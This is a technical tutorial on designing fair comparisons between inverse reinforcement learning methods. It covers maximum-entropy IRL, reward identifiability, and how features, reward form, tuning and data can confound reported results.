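# How to compare inverse reinforcement learning methods fairly: shared features, reward correlation and demonstration likelihood

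## What inverse reinforcement learning estimates and how a comparison becomes confounded

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods that take demonstrations of behaviour, such as the routes that taxi drivers take, and infer a reward function that would account for them. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer specifies the reward, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. Ng and Russell (2000) formally stated the IRL problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* and named two uses for it, teaching a machine a skill by example and finding out what a natural system is optimising. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) reviews later applications, including helicopter flight, driving styles and pedestrian movement.

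Researchers who propose a new IRL algorithm commonly compare its score with that of an older one. If the two algorithms differ in several ways, readers cannot tell from the scores alone which difference mattered.

### The decision problem and its inverse

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard model of a task in which choices have delayed consequences. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state after an action, a distribution over starting states, a reward function r, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of taking action a in state s. Following a policy produces a trajectory of states and actions, and the return of a trajectory is its discounted sum of rewards:

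r(s₀) + γ r(s₁) + γ² r(s₂) + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as the same reward now. An optimal policy has the highest expected return. Rewards can also depend on state–action pairs or whole transitions, which matters for some of the theory below.

For example, a driver might commute from home to the office by either a single stretch of motorway or two local streets in a row. The process has five states (home, motorway, first street, second street, office), and the driver's only choice is which route to take from home. Every episode lasts three moves, so a driver who arrives early waits at the office. Setting γ = 1 keeps the arithmetic simple.

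Arora and Doshi define IRL as the task of finding the reward that best explains a set of demonstrated trajectories, given an MDP without its reward. Suppose the driver takes the motorway on eight mornings out of ten. The task is then to estimate what the driver likes or dislikes about roads, and how strongly. The answer depends on what "best explains" means, which differs between algorithms.

### Features and the linear reward

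With hundreds of thousands of states, a separate reward for each one is more than any realistic set of demonstrations can pin down. Most methods therefore compute the reward from features, which are measured properties of a state or action. The simplest form is the linear reward

r(s) = w · φ(s)

where φ(s) is the list of feature values in state s and w is a list of weights to learn. In the commuting example φ could have two entries, one that equals 1 on the motorway and one that equals 1 on a local street. The features and the functional form together fix the reward class, the set of reward functions that a method can express at all.

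Because the reward is linear in the features, a trajectory's return equals w multiplied by its feature counts, which are the discounted sums of each feature along the trajectory. A learner whose expected feature counts match the demonstrator's therefore earns the same expected return, whatever the true weights are. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built an algorithm on this fact. They noted that it may never recover the expert's reward, even though the resulting policy performs close to the expert's level.

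### Maximum-entropy IRL, step by step

Many different policies can produce the same feature counts, so matching the counts does not single out one policy. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) applied the principle of maximum entropy, choosing the most random distribution over behaviour that matches the demonstrated counts because it adds no preference that the data do not require. Ziebart later refined the idea into maximum causal entropy, where each action depends only on what the agent knows at that moment. In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gleave and Toyer (2022) give a full derivation of the causal version, which has three main steps.

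The first step is to find the form of the policy. Solving the constrained problem with Lagrange multipliers (one multiplier for each feature) gives a policy that satisfies

Q(s, a) = r(s) + γ E[V(s′)]

V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a)

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

and the multipliers turn out to play the part of the reward weights w. Here s′ is the next state, E is the average over next states, and Q is the soft action value. Ordinary planning has a maximum over actions in the second line; the log of summed exponentials is a smooth substitute for it. The result is the soft-optimal policy, which chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its soft value. Better actions are more likely, but mistakes remain possible, so the model can cope with imperfect demonstrators. An assumed rule of this kind, turning a reward into action probabilities, is a behaviour model. Many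 versions of it also multiply the reward by an inverse temperature: a large value makes the predicted choices nearly deterministic, and a small one makes them nearly random.

Next comes the likelihood. The probability of a demonstrated trajectory is a product of the starting probability, the transition probabilities and the action probabilities, and only the action probabilities depend on w. The log-likelihood of the demonstrations is therefore, up to a constant, the sum of log π(a | s) over the demonstrated choices. (When γ is below 1, Gleave and Toyer also discount each term, which keeps the algebra exact.) By the equations above, log π(a | s) equals r(s) + γ E[V(s′)] − V(s). Summed along a trajectory, the V terms cancel one another except at the start, leaving

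L(w) = demonstrated return under w − V(s₀) + constant

where "demonstrated return" is the average over the demonstrations.

The last step is to differentiate. The derivative of the demonstrated return with respect to w is just the demonstrated feature counts. The derivative of V(s₀) is the feature counts that the soft-optimal policy would produce on average. Hence

∇L(w) = demonstrated feature counts − predicted feature counts.

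Each training iteration plans with the current weights, computes the predicted feature counts, and raises the weight of any feature that the demonstrator visits more often than predicted.

In the commuting example, the demonstrated counts are 0.8 for motorway and 0.4 for streets, because two trips in ten pass through two streets each. With both weights at zero, the model predicts an even split, which gives counts of 0.5 and 1.0. The gradient is (0.3, −0.6), so the motorway weight rises and the street weight falls. Training stops when the model gives the motorway a probability of 0.8. The average log-likelihood is then about −0.50 nats (natural-log units) per choice, up from −0.69 at the start.

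Real problems have the same structure but are larger. Ziebart and colleagues modelled the roads around Pittsburgh as an MDP with over 300,000 states and 900,000 actions. They described each road segment by its contribution to 22 feature counts and learned one set of weights from the GPS traces of 25 taxi drivers.

Methods called "maximum entropy" can differ. The 2008 formulation makes the probability of a whole path proportional to the exponential of its reward. This agrees with the causal version when transitions are deterministic, but Gleave and Toyer show that it can predict reckless behaviour when transitions are random. In their example, an agent can take a safe road to a goal with a reward of 1, or a shortcut that reaches the goal half the time and otherwise gives a reward of −100. With a small enough discount factor, the path version predicts that the agent will take the shortcut,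 because it treats the agent as able to choose the lucky outcome for a small penalty.

Random transitions also complicate the link between likelihood and feature matching. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) prove that maximum likelihood and the min-max formulation, which underlies feature matching, have the same solutions given unlimited data. With a finite sample, they prove this only for deterministic transitions. Random transitions introduce a correction term that can make the likelihood problem non-convex.

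### Many rewards, one behaviour

The commuter's fitted motorway probability of 0.8 requires only that the motorway weight minus twice the street weight equal log 4, about 1.39. Weights of (1.39, 0) satisfy this, and so do (0, −0.69). The first reward describes a driver who enjoys motorways and is indifferent to streets, while the second describes a driver who dislikes streets and is indifferent to motorways. Both rewards predict the same choices between these two routes, so observing more mornings on them could not distinguish the two.

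Ng and Russell noticed at the outset that this ambiguity is general. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it is consistent with any demonstrator assumed to be optimal. Less trivial cases come from changes to the reward that don't affect optimal behaviour. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng and colleagues (1999) proved that multiplying the reward by a positive number preserves the optimal policies, as does potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward of each transition, where Φ is any function of the state. When γ = 1, this term rewards the agent for moving to a state of higher potential and penalises it by the same amount for moving back. The two commuter rewards above differ only by such a term. Ng and colleagues also showed that any other kind of change can alter the optimal policy in some MDP.

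Gleave and Toyer extend the shaping result to soft-optimal policies. Unlike shaping, rescaling the reward can change a soft-optimal policy. Doubling the commuter's weights does not affect a strictly optimal driver, who takes the motorway every day, but it makes a soft-optimal driver take it on about 94% of days instead of 80%.

| Change to the reward | Strictly optimal demonstrator | Soft-optimal demonstrator |
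|---|---|---|
| Add the same constant everywhere | Same behaviour, if episodes do not vary in length | Same behaviour, on the same condition |
| Potential shaping | Same behaviour | Same behaviour |
| Multiply by a positive constant | Same behaviour | Different behaviour, unless the inverse temperature changes to compensate |

Adding a constant c to the reward of every state gives both commuting routes an extra 3c, so the difference between them stays the same. This depends on the condition in the top row, which is easy to overlook. If the episode ended on arrival instead, the motorway route would gain 2c and the street route 3c, and with a large enough c the driver would take the streets.

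How much ambiguity remains for a soft-optimal demonstrator? Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give the whole set. For rewards on state–action pairs, every reward consistent with an observed soft-optimal policy has the form

r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

where λ is the reciprocal of the inverse temperature and v is any function of the state. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contains the same characterisation and uses it to pick a single representative from the set. Setting v to zero is instructive: the "reward" is then nothing but the log-probabilities of the observed behaviour, and it fits that behaviour perfectly. For rewards that also depend on the next state, Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, add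 one more freedom, which is to move reward between possible next states while keeping the expected reward of each action fixed.

A strictly optimal demonstrator reveals less about the reward than a soft-optimal one. Skalse and Abate show that a change to the reward cannot be detected from its demonstrations if the same actions stay best in every state. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that a greedy policy shows which action is best but not how much worse the others are. That information comes from how often a soft-optimal demonstrator makes mistakes. Richer data can narrow the possible rewards further, and Cao and colleagues prove that observing agents with suitably different discount rates or transition rules can determine the reward up to a constant.

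### How a comparison becomes confounded

A confound is a difference between two methods, other than the one under study, that could explain why their scores differ. If a new algorithm beats an old one but also uses an extra feature, that feature is a confound. It may have contributed nothing, but the comparison cannot rule it out as an explanation for the better score.

IRL is unusually prone to this problem because many rewards fit the same behaviour, and incidental choices determine which one an algorithm returns. On the commuter data, gradient ascent ends near (0.28, −0.55) when it starts from weights of (0, 0), and near (−0.92, −1.15) when it starts from (−1, −1). The algorithm, features, demonstrations and final likelihood are identical, but the motorway's weight is positive in the first result and negative in the second.

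Seven things can each affect an IRL method's score: the features, the functional form of the reward, the behaviour model, the optimiser, the tuning, the data and the measure. The features and the functional form do so by determining the reward class, the set of reward functions the method can represent. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015) replaces the weighted sum of features with a neural network to escape the limits of linear models. If a later algorithm also uses a network and beats a linear baseline, its whole advantage may come from the network.

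The behaviour model matters even when the reward class stays the same. Ziebart and colleagues compared their path-based model with an action-based one, in which the driver picks each turn in proportion to the exponential of the best return available after it. If three routes are equally good, and one splits off at the first junction while the other two separate later, the path-based model gives each route a probability of a third, whereas the action-based model gives the early-splitting route a half and the others a quarter each. On the taxi data, the average log probability per path was −6.85 for the path-based model and −7.91 for the action-based model, and they matched 78.8% and 77.3% of route distance respectively.

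This is closer to a controlled comparison than most, since the models shared a road network and a set of training trips. But to save computation, Ziebart and colleagues trained their model to pick out the demonstrated path from a restricted class of reasonably good paths rather than from all possible ones. If the reported log probabilities were also computed over that smaller class, some of the gap comes from having fewer paths to share the probability.

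The behaviour model also includes the assumed discount factor and transition rule. Skalse and Abate find that a wrong inverse temperature only rescales the learned reward, whereas even a slightly wrong discount factor or transition rule can lead to very large errors.

Differences in optimisation and tuning can be harder to spot, because researchers often treat them as implementation details. The starting weights in the commuter example are one such difference, and the update rule is another. Ziebart and colleagues used exponentiated gradient descent, which tends to push unneeded weights towards zero, so a rival method trained with plain gradient steps would differ in more than its objective. Tuning covers learning rates, penalties, the length of training and the number of settings a researcher tried before reporting one. Gleave and Toyer point out that Guided Cost Learning, an IRL algorithm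 for continuous control, came with a reward architecture and two regularisers particularly well suited to the goal-reaching tasks its developers tested it on.

The data include the environment as well as the demonstrations, and Gleave and Toyer describe a case where the environment accounts for nearly all of an algorithm's apparent success. In Hopper, a simulation of a one-legged robot, the episode ends when the robot falls, so a fixed positive reward for every step is enough to produce seemingly competent hopping without any learning from demonstrations. Some network architectures force the learned reward to be always positive or always negative, which can make an algorithm appear to solve such a task, or fail at it, regardless of what it has learned. Gleave and Toyer recommend comparing existing algorithms in environments where every episode has the same length.

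The remaining choice is the measure, and Arora and Doshi find fault with each one they consider. The raw distance between learned and true rewards penalises differences that have no effect on behaviour. The share of states where two policies agree can be high even if they disagree at the one state that decides the task. Arora and Doshi prefer the loss in value under the true reward, which can be calculated only in test settings where the true reward is known. Some measures also can't be applied to every method. The maximum-margin method in the taxi study, for example, assigns no probabilities to paths, so it has no log-likelihood to report.

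The appropriate measure depends on what the reward is for. Skalse and Abate observe that a learned reward used for imitation need not match the demonstrator's real intentions if it helps the imitation, while one used to understand an agent's preferences must match them as faithfully as possible. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also analyse imitation quality and error in the reward parameters separately. When the aim is to understand preferences, algorithms can be compared by reward correlation, the correlation between learned and true reward values over a stated set of states or transitions. This measures how well a method recovered the reward that generated the behaviour. When the aim is imitation, they can be compared by held-out log-likelihood, the average log probability that the fitted model gives to demonstrated actions not used in training. This measures how well a method predicts the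 demonstrator's choices. The two commuter runs have exactly the same likelihood on both training and held-out mornings. But if the driver's true weights were −1 for the motorway and −1.19 for each street, the runs' reward correlations over the five states would be about 0.52 and above 0.99.

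## Giving every method the same features

An IRL method cannot recover a preference about something its features do not measure. If two options have identical feature values, any reward computed from those features, whether by a weighted sum or a neural network, is the same for both. A method with better features can therefore outperform one with a better algorithm.

A small example shows the size of the effect. A person repeatedly chooses among three options. Each choice ends the task, so the soft-optimal policy picks each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. Each option has two features, and the true reward weights are (1, −1).

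| Option | Features | True reward | True choice probability | Fitted probability, both features | Fitted probability, first feature only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.576 | 0.576 | 0.394 |
| B | (1, 1) | 0 | 0.212 | 0.212 | 0.394 |
| C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0.212 | 0.212 | 0.212 |

With both features and unlimited data, a maximum-likelihood estimator recovers the true weights exactly. With only the first feature, A and B have the same feature value, so the fitted model must give them equal probability. The person picks A or B 78.8% of the time, so the model assigns 39.4% to each. The learned rewards are 0.62 for A and B and 0 for the third option. Reward correlation drops from 1.0 to 0.5, and the average log-likelihood drops from −0.975 to −1.063 nats per choice, compared with −1.099 for uniform guessing.

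Both runs use the same algorithm, so the whole gap comes from the features. A better algorithm could not close it, because every reward that treats A and B alike has a correlation of at most 0.5 and a log-likelihood of at most −1.063.

A crude optimiser with both features can do better than that. Starting from weights of zero, a single gradient step of size 2 reaches about (0.24, −0.24), which is far short of the correct weights but already gives a log-likelihood of −1.046 and a reward correlation of 1.0. Anyone comparing this unfinished run with the fully trained one-feature model would conclude from both measures that the crude optimiser was the better method.

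### How much a missing feature can cost

Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, put a number on the damage. They assume a true reward w · φ(s), with the weights scaled to length 1, and a learner that receives Aφ(s) instead of φ(s). The matrix A might simply delete some of the features. Their "teaching risk" is

ρ = the largest value of w · v, over vectors v of length at most 1 with Av = 0.

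The vectors v are changes in the features that the learner cannot detect, so ρ measures how much of the true reward lies in those directions. If the learner matches the demonstrator's feature counts perfectly in its own features, their true returns can differ by at most ρ times the distance between their full feature counts.

In the three-option example, the scaled weights are (0.71, −0.71) and the undetectable direction is (0, 1), so ρ is 0.71. The one-feature model gets an expected true reward of 0.394, while the demonstrator gets 0.576. The difference equals the largest loss the bound allows. With both features, ρ is zero.

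The loss can be much worse in a task with several steps. Haug and colleagues describe a row of five cells whose rewards rise from −1 at the left end to 1 at the right. The agent has to move at every step, so the best policy goes right and then alternates between the last two cells. A learner whose only feature marks the middle cell can match the best policy's feature counts exactly by going left, where it collects the worst rewards. This can happen with any algorithm that matches feature counts, including Abbeel and Ng's and maximum-entropy IRL.

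### Making the features identical in practice

It is safest to have every method call a single feature function in shared code. Separate implementations can differ in their units or in how they handle missing values, even when both papers describe the features in the same words. *Does Latent Context Help?* (Vaidheeswaran, Jayakody and colleagues, 2026) is a useful template. It compares reward models on ship voyages in the Canadian Arctic, and every model uses the same 20 features: five environmental measurements such as wind and ice thickness, six terms for location and goal, and nine vessel attributes. It also reports that about 7% of the vessels lack some registry attributes, which the shared code sets to zero.

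All methods should also use the same feature scaling. Vaidheeswaran and colleagues take the logarithm of one plus each ice variable, standardise the remaining features, and clip them at five standard deviations. They compute the means and standard deviations from the training voyages only, so no information about the test voyages leaks into the inputs.

Feature scaling can matter a great deal, even though a weight can always compensate for a change of units. Suppose someone records the second feature of the three-option example in units ten times larger, so that option B has a value of 0.1 instead of 1. A fully trained model would learn a weight of −10. But the gradient for that weight is now ten times smaller, and each change in the weight has a tenth of the effect on the reward, so plain gradient ascent learns this preference a hundred times more slowly. The single step that gave a reward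 correlation of 1.0 now gives 0.51. A penalty on squared weights would also be a hundred times larger for the same preference.

Nonlinear methods are also sensitive to units. Jin, Damianou and colleagues (2015) point out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process* that a Gaussian-process reward assumes similar rewards for states whose features are close together, and changing the units changes which states are close. Clipping makes all values beyond the limit identical, so a method with a tighter limit has less information.

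The methods should also use the same reward inputs, either the state alone or the state and action together. A reward on state–action pairs can fit the observed behaviour perfectly, but a state-only reward generally cannot. In the Arctic study, the linear reward r(s) depends only on the state, whereas the main neural-network reward f(s, a) also takes the action, so comparing the two changes the inputs as well as the functional form. Vaidheeswaran and colleagues also ran a network with a state-only reward, which is a closer match to the linear reward.

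Goal and time information are easy to miss because they often enter through the planner instead of the feature list. The linear model in the Arctic study plans backwards over a fixed number of steps, so its policy depends on how many steps remain. A policy network would need the number of remaining steps as an input to have the same information.

Finally, the researchers should publish the feature list, with each feature's formula, units and scaling, the rule for missing values, and the methods that received it.

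### Finding a hidden difference

The most direct test for a hidden difference is to retrain the baseline with the other method's features. If the baseline improves, the original comparison was at least partly a comparison of features. In the three-option example, the one-feature model would rise from −1.063 to −0.975 nats, and the other method's supposed advantage would disappear.

Another test, which needs no retraining, is to check that each method gives the same reward to states whose published features are identical. A method that gives them different rewards must be using an input that is not on the list.

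A difference in inputs does not always explain a difference in scores, though. *Gridworld navigation* (2026), a benchmark page for the Python package econirl, compares estimators on an 8 × 8 grid whose true reward is a weighted sum of three features. It scores each estimator by the distance between estimated and true choice probabilities, so lower is better. A method called f-IRL scores 0.051 and maximum causal entropy IRL scores 0.363. The two have very different inputs, since f-IRL does not use the three features and instead learns a separate reward for each of the 320 state–action pairs.

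The weaker score is more likely due to the optimisation than to the features. NFXP, a maximum-likelihood estimator from economics, uses the same three features and scores 0.0004, so the features were evidently good enough. None of the three maximum causal entropy runs met its own convergence test, and in one of them the policy collapsed.

### Which features to offer

Researchers must still decide which features to give every method. In a simulation, where they know the true reward, they can test different abilities by providing exactly the features that generate it, adding irrelevant ones, or withholding the true features altogether.

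Giving every method exactly the true features makes the experiment a test of weight estimation. The reward class contains the true reward, so perfect recovery is possible in principle, and any shortfall must come from the data, the optimiser or the behaviour model. However, the results are weak evidence of how the methods would perform in real applications, where no one supplies the right features.

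Researchers can also handicap their own method by giving the true features only to the baseline. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes a method that must infer both the feature functions and the weights, while its maximum-entropy baseline receives the true feature function. The new method still performed best when transferred to two new environments, so its advantage over the baseline cannot be due to being given better features.

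Adding irrelevant features tests whether a method can learn to ignore them. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020) did this in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* with a robot arm carrying a coffee cup. Their true reward gave a weight of 10 to each of two features, such as distance from a laptop, and zero to a third, the cup's orientation.

Some algorithms handle irrelevant features badly. The supplement to *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports results on a driving task for MMPBoost, a nonlinear extension of maximum-margin planning (MMP). MMPBoost mispredicted 27.2% of actions, no better than the 27.0% of plain linear MMP, and the supplement attributes this to the number of irrelevant features. FIRL, a method that constructs its own features, mispredicted 22.9%. Other algorithms are designed to handle irrelevant features. For example, the method in *Nonlinear Inverse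 Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2011) learns how relevant each feature is as part of the fit. A test without irrelevant features would not measure this ability.

If one method filters the feature list before learning, the filter needs its own control. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, test a robot that works out which features its human teacher has neglected and asks for demonstrations about them. In one experiment they add four irrelevant objects to four relevant features, and a language model removes the irrelevant ones before their method chooses what to ask about. The random baselines choose from all eight, so part of any advantage could come from the filter. Their method also beats the random baselines in an experiment with only the four relevant features, where no filter is needed.

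Withholding the true features and providing only raw measurements or rough proxies tests how well a method performs when its reward class is wrong. Perfect recovery may then be impossible for any method, so researchers should report the highest possible score. For linear rewards, this maximum is easy to calculate. It is the correlation between the true reward and the fitted values from regressing the true reward on the shared features, over the same states that the evaluation uses. In the three-option example with one feature, the maximum is 0.5. A score of 0.45 is close to that maximum, but it would be poor if the method had both features.

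### An experiment that varies only the features

*Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki, 2024) reverses the usual comparison by using maximum-entropy IRL throughout and changing the features. The study therefore directly measures how much features can matter.

The candidate features are the state variables, their squares and their pairwise products, because a policy that matches the demonstrator's average on every feature then also matches the mean and covariance of the demonstrated states.

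To choose among the candidate features, the procedure first estimates how common each demonstrated state is, using a kernel density estimate (a smoothed histogram). It multiplies these probabilities along each trajectory to get a rough trajectory probability. In maximum-entropy IRL, a trajectory's log-probability depends on its features, so the procedure uses an F-statistic to rank each candidate by how strongly it is related to the estimated log-probability, and keeps the highest-ranked ones. Multiplying separate state probabilities ignores the order of the states, but it doesn't require knowing the transition rule.

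The study compares the selected features with four alternatives: the raw state variables, all the candidates, a random subset, and features the researchers picked by hand through trial and error. For each set, the algorithm learns a reward and trains a policy on it. The table gives that policy's average true return over ten test runs, so higher is better. The last column shows ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward as a benchmark.

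| Task | Raw state | All candidates | Random | Hand-picked | Selected | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum (swing up and balance) | −467.78 | −220.81 | −846.87 | −214.13 | −216.84 | −156.99 |
| CartPole (balance a pole on a cart) | 8.4 | 114.71 | 8.41 | 92.86 | 454.9 | 500.00 |
| Acrobot (swing a two-link arm up to a height) | −500 | −132.32 | −499.83 | −500 | −134.64 | −73.50 |

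On CartPole, changing only the features raised the score from 8.4 to 454.9, out of a possible 500. If two research groups had each used its own features and algorithm, readers could easily have credited the algorithm with that difference. By the researchers' own standard, the selected features succeeded on all three tasks, the full candidate set on two, the hand-picked features on one, and the raw and random features on none.

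The CartPole row also shows that a longer feature list can do worse. The full candidate set includes every selected feature, so it can express every reward that the selected set can, but it scored 114.71 while the selected set scored 454.9. Baimukashev and colleagues suggest that noise or spurious correlations between features and rewards may be the cause. Extra features can raise the best achievable score, but with limited data and training they can also make that score harder to approach.

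Each number is an average over ten runs, and the study gives no spread for the five feature sets, so the small gaps on Pendulum and Acrobot (−214 against −217, and −132 against −135) probably mean little. The tasks may also confound the comparison. CartPole ends when the pole falls, so a reward that is always positive would nearly solve it. Acrobot ends when the arm reaches its target, so a reward that is always negative would nearly solve it. Unlike the raw variables alone, squared features can easily produce a reward with a constant sign. Some of their advantage may therefore come from the problem with variable-length episodes that Gleave and Toyer describe.

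### When equal inputs are not equally usable

Two methods can receive the same features without being able to make the same use of them. Binary World is an extreme case. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* introduced this test, and Jin and colleagues reused it. Each cell of a grid is randomly red or blue, and its features are the colours of the nine cells in the 3 × 3 block centred on it. The reward is 1 if exactly four of the nine are blue, −1 if exactly five are, and 0 otherwise.

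The nine colours determine the reward, so every method has all the information it needs. But a linear reward can only be a weighted sum of the colours, and the true reward goes up and then sharply down as the number of blue cells grows. Over all 512 possible blocks, the best linear reward has a correlation of only about 0.23 with the true one. If the features were instead "exactly four blue" and "exactly five blue", a linear reward with weights of 1 and −1 would match the true one exactly. Jin and colleagues found, as expected, that the linear methods did poorly on this test and that their own nonlinear method recovered the reward most accurately. The result is strong evidence about functional form, but it doesn't show that the linear methods are worse at inference.

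Some features stay constant during an episode, such as the size of a ship or the weather on a particular day. In an appendix, Vaidheeswaran and colleagues state that such a feature has no effect on the soft-optimal policy when the reward is linear.

The proof works backwards from the end of the episode. Suppose every episode has H steps, and write the reward as r(s) + c, where c is the constant feature multiplied by its weight. After the last step there is no value left, with or without c. Now suppose that at step t + 1 the constant has raised the soft value of every state by the same amount, k. Then at step t:

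1. Q(s, a) = r(s) + c + γ E[V(s′)] rises by c + γk for every action.
2. V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a) rises by c + γk as well, because a term common to every action comes out of the sum.
3. log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s) does not change, because the two increases cancel.

Step 2 also means that all the states at step t have risen by the same amount, so the argument repeats back to the start of the episode. ∎

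A nonlinear reward can avoid this because it can combine the constant feature with one that varies. Suppose the commuter from the previous section takes the motorway on 80% of dry days and 50% of wet ones, and half of all days are wet. A linear reward with a "wet day" feature adds the same amount to both routes, so its best prediction is 65% every day, for a log-likelihood of −0.647 nats per choice. A neural network can learn that rain makes the motorway less attractive, so it can predict both percentages correctly and score −0.597. Adding the feature "motorway on a wet day" lets the linear method match the network exactly.

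The proof depends on every episode having the same number of rewarded steps. Vaidheeswaran and colleagues say that the argument also applies when reaching the goal ends the episode with a value of zero, but this is not true in general, because when routes differ in length, the constant adds more to the longer ones, just as it did for the commuter whose episode ended on arrival. In their own results, removing the nine vessel attributes, which never change during a voyage, lowered the linear model's held-out log-likelihood from −1.757 to −1.896 nats per decision. If the attributes had cancelled, removing them should have made no difference. The linear model was probably using them, but only to adjust how strongly each ship prefers short routes. The network could also use them to adjust how each ship responds to ice.

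There is a general rule behind these cases. Differentiating the soft-optimal equations with respect to the weights gives

∇ log π(a | s) = μ(s, a) − μ(s)

where μ(s, a) is the discounted feature counts expected after taking action a, and μ(s) is their average over the actions that the policy might take. A feature can influence a linear method's predictions only if some action changes its expected count.

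A useful check before any comparison is to calculate these differences and see how many of the weights they can separate. econirl recommends a similar check but applies it only to the immediate features. It concludes that a step penalty and a distance feature "cancel out of every choice probability" because they are the same for every action in a given state. That is too strong, because the action determines the next state, where those features may have different values. For example, the commuter's two features depend only on the state, yet they determine the choice of route.

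Even a feature that passes this check may be impossible to learn from a particular set of demonstrations. Merker and colleagues give the example of a person teaching a robot to carry a cup past a laptop. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright, so the distance to the laptop varies between demonstrations. The robot cannot tell whether the person doesn't care about that distance or was too focused on the cup to control it. In the extreme case, every weight on that feature fits the data equally well. Comparing that weight across methods would then reflect their starting weights or penalties rather than what they inferred from the demonstrations.

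### Methods that learn their own features

The main objection to shared features is that they penalise methods designed to learn better ones. Jin and colleagues describe reliance on handcrafted features as a bottleneck, particularly when those features cannot capture the true reward. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses convolutional layers, which scan a map for local patterns, so nobody has to design spatial features in advance. If a comparison reduces the map to a few summary numbers that suit a linear baseline, the convolutional layers have no local patterns to learn from.

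The objection is reasonable, so researchers should instead give a feature-learning method and the baselines the same raw inputs, such as the same map or joint positions. They should then run the baselines again with the features that the method learned.

This second run is usually easy. Many networks compute a set of intermediate values and then take a weighted sum of them as the reward. Researchers can train the network on the training demonstrations, freeze everything below the last layer, and give the intermediate values to a linear baseline as its features. The baseline can then represent the network's exact reward, as well as others. If the baseline matches the network on held-out data, the learned features explain the network's original advantage. If it does worse, the cause is probably the objective, the optimiser or the regularisation, and the next section's two-by-two design can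 help separate the effect of the reward's form from the other factors.

Bobu and colleagues follow the first half of this advice in their robot-arm study. In their method, a person teaches a missing feature by guiding the arm from states where the feature is strong to states where it is weak. The baseline is a neural network that learns a reward from demonstrations. To make the comparison fair, they gave the network the raw positions and the features that their own method already had. They also gave it more data, with an average of 61 states per demonstration against 39 per guided movement. Their method still recovered the reward more accurately at every amount of data.

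The methods still differ in the type of human input they receive. The guided movements teach the missing feature directly, whereas the demonstrations reveal it only through its effect on behaviour. So the experiment is good evidence that guided movements teach a feature more efficiently, but it does not show that the method draws better inferences from the same information. The later journal version, *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), includes a procedure that comes closer to separating the effect of the input from that of the inference method. It learns the features from guided movements and then fits their weights with standard maximum-entropy IRL on ordinary demonstrations.

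The journal version also included a linear baseline, which consistently did worse than the neural network. But that baseline used random features, so its poor score does not show how well a linear method would have done with the learned ones. If a linear method had matched the network using those features, the features would explain the network's performance. That would still be a worthwhile result, but the researchers should then claim a better way to learn features rather than a better way to infer rewards.

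## Changing one component at a time: reward form, tuning and training budget

Even when two methods use identical features, any one of several other differences can determine which one scores better: the functional form of the reward, the number of parameters, the regularisation (penalties that discourage extreme or complicated solutions), the optimiser, the number of demonstrations, the tuning effort or the quality of the code.

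The number of demonstrations can change how large one method's advantage over another appears. In *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning*, Arulkumaran and Lillrank (2021) trained simulated robots to copy demonstrated movements. In the 2023 revision of their study, a method called GAIL earned a return of 5,110 on a two-legged walking task after five demonstrations, while behavioural cloning, which learns to predict the demonstrator's action in each state, earned 909. After 25 demonstrations, GAIL earned 5,056 and behavioural cloning 4,956. A researcher who tested only five demonstrations would therefore report a more than fivefold advantage for GAIL that almost disappears with 25.

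The basic remedy is to start from the baseline, swap in one component of the new method, and run it again. If two components differ, testing every combination takes four runs.

### The two-by-two design

Suppose a new method comes with new features. The table gives invented held-out log-likelihoods, in nats per decision, for every combination of method and features.

| | Old features | New features | Gain from the features |
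|---|---|---|---|
| Old method | −1.60 | −1.35 | 0.25 |
| New method | −1.55 | −1.30 | 0.25 |
| Gain from the method | 0.05 | 0.05 | |

The usual comparison includes only the runs that scored −1.60 and −1.30, so the new algorithm appears to improve the score by 0.30 nats. The other two runs show that 0.25 nats of this improvement come from the features and 0.05 from the algorithm.

Here the new algorithm improves the score by the same amount with either set of features. When the gains differ, the algorithm and features interact, and the size of the interaction is the difference between the two gains. If the new algorithm with the new features scored −1.15 instead, the gain would be 0.05 nats with the old features and 0.20 with the new ones, an interaction of 0.15. The algorithm's contribution would then depend on the features, so the researchers should report both gains.

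The rainy-day commuter in the previous section is an extreme example. Adding only the "wet day" feature or only the neural network gives no improvement, so the whole gain of 0.05 nats comes from their interaction.

Interactions are harder to measure than simple gains. If each of the four scores has an independent standard error of s, the standard error is about 1.4s for a gain and 2s for the interaction. With s = 0.02, an interaction smaller than about 0.08 nats is hard to tell from noise. Scoring all four runs on the same held-out trajectories and taking the differences trajectory by trajectory usually reduces this noise a lot, because a trajectory that is hard to predict tends to lower all four scores.

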